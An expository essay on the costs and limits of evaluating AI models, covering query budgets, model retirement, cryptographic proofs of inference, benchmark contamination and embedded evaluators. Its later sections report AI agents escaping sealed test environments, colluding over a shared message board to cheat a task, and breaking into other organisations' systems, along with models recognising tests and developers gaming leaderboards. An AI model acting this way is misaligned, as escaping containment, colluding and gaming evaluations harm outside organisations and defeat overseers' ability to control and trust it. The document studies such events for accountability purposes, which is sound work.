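### What it costs to find a rare behaviour

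Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one reply out of 1,000. A researcher needs about 3,000 independent replies for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, by the same $3/p$ rule that sets the size of a face recognition test. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows what 3,000 runs of two kinds of test would cost, and how long they would take at the million tokens a minute that OpenAI's lowest usage tier allows.

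| Each run | Total tokens | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Shortest time on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short exchange: 1,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 6 million | $180 | $144 | 6 minutes |
| An agent's task: 100,000 tokens in, 20,000 out | 360 million | $6,000 | $4,800 | 6 hours |

OpenAI halves its price for batch jobs that can wait, which lowers the cost of the short test to $90, well within a $1,000 grant. At the standard price, the same grant pays for only 500 runs of the agent's task, which gives a 39% chance of seeing the behaviour. With discounts for repeated input, the grant would cover somewhat more runs.

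For short exchanges, reading the replies takes longer than generating them. At a minute each, a person needs 50 hours to read 3,000 replies. An AI grader is faster, but if three of those replies are harmful and it wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 30 false alarms.

The replies also have to be independent, which researchers often get wrong. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always produces the dangerous advice and the others never do. A team that sends 30 prompts 100 times each makes 3,000 queries but has only a 3% chance of including a bad prompt. It would have a much better chance if it sent 3,000 different prompts once each, drawn from real use of the product.

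Seeing a behaviour once doesn't establish how common it is. Estimating a rate of one in 1,000 to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 replies, which cost $5,760 on Astra at the standard price. Researchers need three million queries, at a cost of $180,000, for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million replies. A popular product could produce such a behaviour every day without outside researchers on ordinary budgets ever seeing it. Usage logs or white-box searches are better than more queries for studying behaviours that rare.

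### Models that disappear

Karvonen and Marks tested several models for hiring bias, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, so nobody can now repeat that test through the company's own API, though some cloud services set their own retirement dates. GPT-4o shuts down on 14 January 2027. Researchers can still repeat the experiments on the four open models.

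Such losses are routine. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 shut down on 11 December 2026, and all fine-tuned versions of a model become unavailable when their base model does. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, although it gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and it may give two weeks for preview models. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for about 14 months, less time than many studies need to go from first experiment to journal publication. Access can also stop without warning, as it temporarily did for Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

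Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, as it has already done with Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that researchers can still request this 2024 model through the API, and that the cost of keeping old models running rises roughly in line with their number. That cost is a good reason not to run every model all year, but a weaker reason to refuse a scheduled week in which researchers could repeat published tests on a retired model, since the developer already has the weights. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down, so running retired models for limited use is evidently feasible.

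Until developers offer this, a researcher should save every prompt, reply, date and setting, and ask a second team to repeat the main result before the shutdown date. Running the same experiment on an open model also helps, because anyone can check the method later.

### How far open models can stand in

With open weights, researchers can inspect, alter and retrain a model without asking permission. Hardware is the main expense. A model with 400 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, so it needs a server, while much smaller models run on a single graphics card.

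The best open models trail the leading closed ones by some months. This delay hardly matters for many research questions. A method for detecting lies, or for removing racial bias from hiring decisions, is still worth developing on an older model. The delay is a problem for research on what the newest models can do. Some of the dropped projects that Bucknall and Trager heard about concerned behaviours that appear only in the most capable systems.

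An open model also comes without the filters, the rerouting and the staff who watch for abuse in a company's product. Experiments on such a model can show that a certain prompt defeats its training to refuse, but not whether a company's product would have blocked the prompt.

Findings don't always carry over between models either. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors, for example, scored unevenly across models. A sensible approach is to develop a test on several open model families, write down what it predicts for the closed model, and use the query budget to check that prediction. If results differ across the open models, the researcher has good grounds for requesting access to the closed one.

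### The security objection

Developers worry most about theft of the weights, because nobody can recall a leaked copy. But few evaluators need a copy, so developers can keep the weights on their own servers and let evaluators study them through an interface. Some information still gets out that way. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used output probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and warn that activations and gradients could expose more, possibly including weights. Harrington and Vermeulen noted in 2024 that researchers had identified only the top layer from a model's raw output scores. Limiting how much data an evaluator can export would reduce this risk and still allow most studies.

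A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its replies, which is known as distillation. According to Finout, Claude Fable 5 has a distillation filter that passes suspicious queries to another model. Research accounts add little to the risk, since any customer can collect replies. Access to a model's full written reasoning is more sensitive because developers often hide it from customers.

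Unguarded versions pose a more serious problem. A malicious evaluator could use one to plan an attack, but the known cases were failures of testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without cyber safeguards. OpenAI's models broke out of the company's own test environment in July, so keeping outsiders away would not have solved the problem. Anyone who runs an unguarded model needs a sealed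 environment and someone watching it.

Attackers also target evaluators. In August, METR (2026) published an account of two incidents. In one, in March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login check and exposed the server to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for its API key and received it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credit that a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely use enormous numbers of tokens, and because the developer's system could not cap spending on such a key.

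In May, attackers who apparently wanted money, and perhaps access to leading models, targeted METR. Using AI agents for much of the work, they tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages and scanned new services for weaknesses. At the time, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that could have exposed unpublished results, including some sensitive model data that was in the database by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR concluded that the attackers had probed the service but not discovered the bug or reached any non-public data.

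METR separates its work on public models from anything involving private models, hidden reasoning or company secrets. That separation limited the damage in March, because the researcher involved had no access to sensitive material. By May the separation had already broken down, and METR was lucky. METR has since hired a security lead, isolated its public websites from its internal systems and added spending alerts where it can.

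These incidents partly support the objection. Each new evaluator gives attackers another way in, and a small university group will usually have weaker defences than METR. But the thief in March was able to use only public models, and the developer could have reduced the loss with a spending limit. A developer that grants access should issue a separate key for each project, with a spending cap, an alert for unusual use and an expiry date. It should also be prepared to pay for some of the evaluator's security.

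### Studying a model without holding it

**Remote execution** is the simplest way to permit white-box work without handing over the weights:

1. The researcher writes the analysis and tries it out on an open model.
2. The developer's staff check the code and run it on the company's servers, where it can read or change activations while the model works.
3. The system releases only the agreed results, such as averages or a detector's scores, and logs every operation.
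4. The researcher's account closes automatically on an agreed date.

The main burden is staff time, and Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may have few people with the right experience. The method also requires trust, because the researcher can't confirm that the server ran the right model or returned the true activations.

**Protected hardware** can supply part of that confirmation. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* summarises a scheme that Anthropic and Pattern Labs published in June 2025. As a server starts up, a security chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software. A separate key server compares the fingerprints with the expected values and releases encryption keys only if they match, so weights encrypted with those keys can be read only on a machine running approved software. A signed copy of the record could also show a researcher which software ran.

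Anthropic described the scheme as an early sketch. NVIDIA's guarantee for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks, so the hardware protects better against theft over a network than against the owner of the site where it is kept, which matters if the researcher suspects the developer. Charnock and colleagues add that secure enclaves, a form of protected hardware, require all parties to be online at the same time.

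**Cryptographic proofs** remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. The researcher sends a prompt, and the developer returns the reply with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The researcher can check the proof without the weights. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about them.

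ZKAudit, a 2024 system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, extends this to entire audits. The developer commits to the training data as well, proves that training on those data produced the weights, and then proves the result of a calculation the auditor requests, such as a search for copyrighted works. The demonstrations used image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which are far smaller than leading language models.

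By 2026, researchers could produce cryptographic proofs for the replies of much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one such system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. The figures for the older zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
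| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text and cost 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Proving all 3,000 replies in the earlier test would cost $192 and occupy one graphics card for 77 hours. A researcher who only wants to know whether the developer secretly switched models can check far fewer. If the developer switched models in 5% of replies, a random sample of 60 would include at least one switched reply 95% of the time, and proving those 60 would cost less than $4. This works only if the developer doesn't know in advance which replies the researcher will choose.

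The time a proof takes depends heavily on whether it runs on graphics cards. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for just 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, took almost nine minutes on ordinary processors.

The proofs also cover an altered version of the model. Ordinary language models use rounded decimal arithmetic whose results can vary slightly with the hardware, so Solberg converts the model to exact whole-number arithmetic. The converted model's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, although newer Qwen models' scores on two benchmarks fall by less than two points. A proof applies to the product only if the developer serves customers the converted version.

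Sable isn't yet suitable for closed models, because about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token. The proof doesn't check the random choices a model makes when generating text, and it still passes if someone cuts a reply short. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster method, which records the computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then checks one path of neurons through the network, but each check reveals the weights along that path.

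Proofs about training are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Those times are for a challenge of only 512 tokens, whereas developers train leading models on trillions. An auditor could use such a method for spot checks, but a claim that a dataset contained nothing else would still depend on the developer's records.

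## Access to testing materials

Researchers need the testing materials to judge whether a test's questions were sound and its grading fair, but developers often publish little more than the score. A cryptographic proof can establish which model gave an answer, but it cannot establish the quality of the question or the grading.

### What a test consists of

The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. FrontierMath is a useful example because Epoch AI publishes most of the procedure but keeps nearly all the problems secret. The middle column of this table draws on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

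| Part | In FrontierMath | What can go wrong unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 338 problems with answers, 12 of them public | Some questions or answers contain errors |
| Prompt | Detailed instructions, including advice to plan first | The wording suits one model better than another |
| Tools and limits | Python, and up to a million tokens per problem | One model gets more computing power |
| Grading rule | One point if the model's program returns the right answer, otherwise none | The grader rejects correct answers |
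| Attempts | One per problem in a standard run | A developer reports the best of several |
| Transcripts | Published for the public problems | Nobody can see how the model reached its answer |

A model's test score can depend on the number of runs, the software around the model, the computing power used and the set of problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 hardest problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either run solved it raised the score to 17%. OpenAI's own FrontierMath scores for its o3 model differed from Epoch's, and the scores alone don't show why. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible reasons: OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computing power, or an earlier set of 180 problems instead of 290.

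Transcripts can show how a model reached its answer, which a score can't. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no earlier model had solved, it appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Saved answers also make grading mistakes easier to fix. In January 2026, Epoch found a fault in its grader for one problem and could re-mark old answers without running the models again.

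A standards committee needs all six parts before it can try out a test in several laboratories.

### Leaks and hidden errors

Publishing a test lets anyone repeat it, but the questions end up in the web text that developers use to train models, which can happen without anyone intending to cheat. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment with GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems written to resemble the popular public set GSM8k. Some models in the Phi and Mistral families were up to 13% less accurate on GSM1k than on GSM8k.

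Not every public test has this problem. *GIM* (2026) compared the scores of 47 model configurations on the public and private questions of one test. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.97, and no model did suspiciously well on the public questions. Those questions could still leak into the training data of later models.

Keeping test questions secret prevents leaks, but it also means few people can check the questions for mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the total. By then people had been citing FrontierMath scores for a year and a half. Public tests have errors too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of problems that models often failed in a public coding test. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed checks that rejected working solutions. Because the test is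 public, anyone with the skill could have done that audit.

Such errors can hide real differences between models. On GSM8k, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors, but after researchers cleaned up the questions, Llama made eight times as many as Claude. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that secrecy also concentrates power, because the holder of a private test has sole control over who may take it, when it changes and how it is scored.

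### How many questions a comparison needs

The obvious check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. Suppose a model scores 70% on a public test and 62% on a fresh private one. Part of that gap may be luck, since any two sets of questions will give somewhat different scores. If the scores are $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n_1$ and $n_2$ questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

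$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With 200 questions in each set, an eight-point drop in score has a margin of error of about 9 points. The true drop could be anywhere from −1 to 17 points, so the comparison neither shows contamination nor rules it out. With 1,000 questions in each set, the margin falls to about 4 points, and an eight-point drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of this size, researchers need about 550 questions in each set. Running the same 200 questions five times doesn't help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from which questions are in the set.

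Even a clear drop may only mean that the new questions are harder. Researchers can check this by giving both sets of questions to a model whose training ended before the public test appeared. If its score also falls by eight points, contamination isn't the cause.

### Four ways to share a test without spoiling it

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden set held by a neutral body | The procedure and the scores | Everyone relies on that body to write good questions |
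| Public sample, private remainder | The style of the questions, and any gap between the two scores | A small private part gives an imprecise answer |
| Regular replacement | Everything, once the old questions are public | Good questions are expensive, and scores from different editions are hard to compare |
| Inspection under confidentiality | Chosen reviewers see everything, and others see their verdict | The reviewers may be too few or too close to the developer |

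NIST tested face recognition on photographs that vendors never saw. In July 2026 it launched AITE, a similar voluntary programme for AI models. Defense One (2026) reports that the first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

A hidden test set is harder to protect when the model is closed, because the questions have to pass through the developer's servers. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents, therefore requires the model's operator to agree not to train on the private questions, have staff read them, or keep them beyond brief technical logs. The private test doesn't go ahead without an adequate guarantee. These are sensible terms for any agreement, though the evaluator can't see whether the operator follows them.

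Cruz and Aji propose a form of regular replacement modelled on the mathematics Olympiad:

1. The organisers publish the rules, limits and scoring method, but not the kinds of task.
2. They seal the tasks in an encrypted file and publish its fingerprint, so that anyone can confirm later that nobody changed them.
3. Developers hand over a fixed model, or commit to a fixed version behind an API.
4. The organisers run every model with the same software.
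5. They release the tasks and the grading code.

This would give outsiders nearly everything they need, though each set of tasks is new only the first time it is used. It also can't prevent the developer of a closed model from seeing the tasks during the event.

A few tests need no secrecy. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ask models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, and a computer checks every proof. They can publish the questions and software because no one had an answer to leak. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem, and the other four models scored zero. The test becomes less useful as problems are solved, because the solutions may enter the training data of later models. According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems. The method also works only where a machine can verify an answer, which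 excludes most questions about safety.

For most other tests, it is probably best for the owner to publish a sample of the questions, keep a large remainder private, and release the private questions as it replaces them.

### FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, and many people understood that no AI company would see the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3's result, which Fortune (2025) gives as just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models such as GPT-4. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

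The line left out the most important facts, which came out after a contractor posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. Epoch had told the mathematicians who wrote the problems not to discuss them even by email, but many of them hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except for 50 unfinished problems, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

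Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters on the post said that a developer could benefit without training on them, by testing many versions of a model and keeping whatever raised the score. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. OpenAI announced its 25% score before anyone independent could check it. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine, but said that Epoch had not yet verified it and was still building the held-back set.

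The held-back problems have since allowed a partial check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the main set. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the 53 whose solutions Epoch held back. By the formula above, this ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, and even an unlimited number of problems in the larger group would leave a margin of 13 points.

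On the 48 hardest problems, the gap was reversed, with the model solving 25% of the 28 that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it couldn't. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. OpenAI had never seen five of the eight hard problems that GPT-5 Pro solved. None of these results suggests that OpenAI's access inflated its scores, but a held-back set of about 50 problems could reveal only a very large advantage.

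Epoch now states exactly which problems OpenAI can see, and the test's main page links to a conflict-of-interest statement. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the test. Anyone who accepts a developer's money to build a test should secure three things in the contract: the right to disclose the funding from the start, a ban on using the questions to train or tune models, and a set of questions withheld from the developer that is large enough to detect the advantage critics will suspect.

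### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena looked like a way to avoid leaks altogether. A visitor types any question, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that the probability of model $i$ beating model $j$ is

$$P(i > j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their matchups. Visitors keep asking new questions, so there is no fixed test for models to memorise.

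*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found two other ways to gain an advantage. Developers could enter unreleased variants under false names, see how each performed, and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The study found no private variants from academic laboratories.

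Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because every score is partly luck. To demonstrate this, the team entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

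The other advantage was data, because developers receive the questions that visitors put to their models. Google had received an estimated 19.2% of all questions and OpenAI 20.4%, while the 83 models with open weights that were not fully open source had received 29.7% between them. Some questions also recur, and 7.3% of those asked in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. When the team trained a small model on a mixture with 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate against another model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly.

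LMArena, which runs the Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain might not carry over to the Arena itself. That is fair, although rankings on the two are very similar. It also said that open models had 40.9% of the data, which is close to the 38.6% in Singh and colleagues' own figures once fully open-source models are included. LMArena added that any developer could test variants, under a policy it had published in March 2024.

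The sharpest disagreement was over how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the size of the effect depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena is right that new votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but the developer keeps the advantage of having chosen the variant that Arena visitors like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model.

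Llama 4 shows why that can mislead. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The downloadable version was different. Most of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but LMArena's statement supports their concern.

The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Scores from private testing count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena has also published its ranking software, and it keeps a public list of retired models and a log of changes in method. In May 2026, its *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded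 that voters in a new type of contest favoured the model on the left, and that Arena had corrected for this.

But Arena did not adopt the main recommendations, which were to publish every variant's score and set a firm limit on the number of variants. Developers may still test many variants, see the results privately and receive the conversations. An earlier version of the rules required 2,000 new votes after heavy private testing, but the current version requires "enough" new votes. Readers of the leaderboard still can't see how many variants a developer tested to get a score.

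### Tests of dangerous behaviour

Publishing a safety test carries risks that publishing a mathematics test doesn't. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards can help people misuse it, and the answer key to a test of weapons knowledge may be dangerous. If a test's scenarios enter training data, a model may learn to recognise the test and behave well only when tested. Test transcripts carry both risks, because they contain the scenario as well as the model's response.

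Yet if all testing materials stay secret, a developer can announce that its model refused 99% of harmful requests and nobody can tell whether the requests were difficult. Shared guidance offers little help because the best-practice document published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and tests of AI agents.

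*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a secret model with secret prompts. In the first pilot, the model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The reserve is part of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The model and the prompts entered protected hardware in encrypted form, and the computation could start only after each side had checked the signed record of the software and approved the code. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, then decrypted and graded the replies. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second pilot with its own prompts.

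The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. Some of the model's software remained closed to inspection because Google could not easily rewrite all of it in open-source form, and AVERI accepted this. The machine was in Google's cloud, and a Google service verified the record of what was running. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google. Even a perfect version of this setup would only hide the prompts from the developer, and nobody else would learn whether the prompts were good. To judge that, outside experts have to read the prompts in confidence, or examine a company's own tests on its premises, as in the review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

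Developers can sort safety materials by risk instead of withholding everything. They can publish the grading rules, the number of items in each category and a few harmless examples, and give vetted evaluators the full prompts and transcripts. Once a test has been replaced, its owner can publish the items that reviewers judge safe. A unique marker in the published file can help keep it out of training data, but only if developers filter for the marker.

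### What a developer should release

Early in 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Adamczewski and Bloom list what is often missing from announcements of AI results in mathematics, including the failures, the cost and how much people helped. To let others repeat a result, a developer should release:

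- the exact model version, the date, the settings and which safeguards were on;
- the full prompt, the tools, the surrounding software and the limits on time and tokens;
- the items or, if they are secret, a random sample, a description of how people wrote and checked them, and a fingerprint of the full set;
- the grading rules, including the name, version and prompt of any AI judge and how often it agrees with people;
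- the number of attempts, how they were combined into a score, and the results of every variant tested;
- the result for each item with its transcript, or access to transcripts under confidentiality where they are dangerous;
- the margin of error;
- who paid for the test, who has seen the questions or answers, and when.

Before publishing, the developer can give this package to a team that had no part in the work. If that team's score falls outside the margin of error, the package is probably missing something important.

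## Working inside the company

Another team can repeat a developer's test if it has all the testing materials. But those materials don't show what staff did when a monitor raised an alarm, or how much AI has sped up the company's research. That evidence is in internal records, unreleased models and employees' knowledge. In 2026 several organisations began to collect it as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work temporarily inside a developer's offices and systems.

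It is cheaper for the company to write up the evidence itself and send it to an outside reviewer, but the reviewer then depends on what the company chose to collect. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the models, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one employee's blank answer as a no. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all answered no, as many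 as 17% of all staff might have disagreed.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 supported that conclusion and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. Outsiders could check that claim by using the model. They can't use it to check whether a company's research has become 1.5 times or twice as fast, because customers never see the research.

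### The comparison with bank supervision

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. The Alignment Research Center had used the same example in its comment to NTIA. The comparison is helpful in some ways, because supervisors who spend years inside a bank can read its files and question its staff, so they can notice when the official account doesn't match the files. Those who have supervised several banks can also tell when one is unusually careless.

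However, bank supervisors have legal powers that embedded evaluators lack. A bank can't choose its examiners, refuse them its records or end an inquiry halfway, and the supervisors can order it to change. Embedded evaluators work at the company's invitation. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that OpenAI has invited in, can ask for more access during its stay, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves.

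Confidentiality also limits evaluators more than it limits American bank examiners, who keep most of their findings secret but can act on them. Evaluators can't order a company to do anything, so most of their influence comes from publishing. A company that can remove evidence from their reports can take away much of that influence.

Bank supervisors also have written rules to measure banks against, such as minimum levels of capital. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Even with rules and legal powers, supervisors sometimes fail. The Federal Reserve's own review acknowledged that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but did not make the bank fix them in time. A company that admits evaluators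 therefore needs someone with the authority to act on what they find.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents, each running in its own sealed environment, found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. The agents were trying to cheat on the task that OpenAI had set them, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face to get the answers.

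OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. The report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August, about six weeks after the events.

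The agreement limited the investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. According to Redwood Research, the investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the intruders got, or whether OpenAI had investigated properly and planned the right repairs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the team to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, but the team says the work focused "mostly" on that week.

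Within that scope, the investigators wrote a 91-page analysis, while OpenAI's own technical report is 37 pages long. They stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. METR and Redwood took no payment for the work.

The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than the team could read in six days. At one a minute, a person would need about 146 eight-hour days to read them all, and three people on site for six days have at most 18 working days between them. The team must have relied on searches, samples or software to find the important passages, which makes it more regrettable that METR left the prompts and code out of its appendix on methods.

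Goyal and colleagues noted that the investigators also could not query the main model involved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as a research prototype for internal use that the company never meant to release. Investigators can learn from records what the agents did and what reasons they wrote down. To find out what caused the behaviour, they would need to rerun the model with one condition changed, which nobody outside OpenAI could do. Such a test might remove the message board or add an explicit instruction not to leave the test environment.

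The most serious gap concerned the company's conduct. Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI missed several chances to notice the problem, beginning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. That was about six weeks before the week the investigation focused on. The agreed scope excluded safeguards and management, and therefore the question of why nobody followed up on the observation. Readers have only OpenAI's account of these matters. OpenAI had hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but the METR and Redwood team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

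Jackson and Ford consider the limits of the investigation more alarming than the incident. That seems too harsh on the investigators, who answered a narrow question in detail and said plainly which questions they had not examined. The criticism applies better to OpenAI, which chose the scope. The company could have known what a broader inquiry would involve, because on 28 July METR had published a guide to investigating such incidents, which set out the questions to answer and the access investigators might need to answer them.

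### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic took much longer and examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, a question that only internal evidence could settle. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements. METR staff were there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, together doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, and held about 15 interviews with employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

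The company offered a wide range of evidence. METR's list, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for internal models, the company's own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

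Most of the METR staff involved concluded that, on tasks with a clear goal, Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The acceleration is a ratio of two slopes:

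$$a = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025}}$$

METR estimated $a$ at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4.

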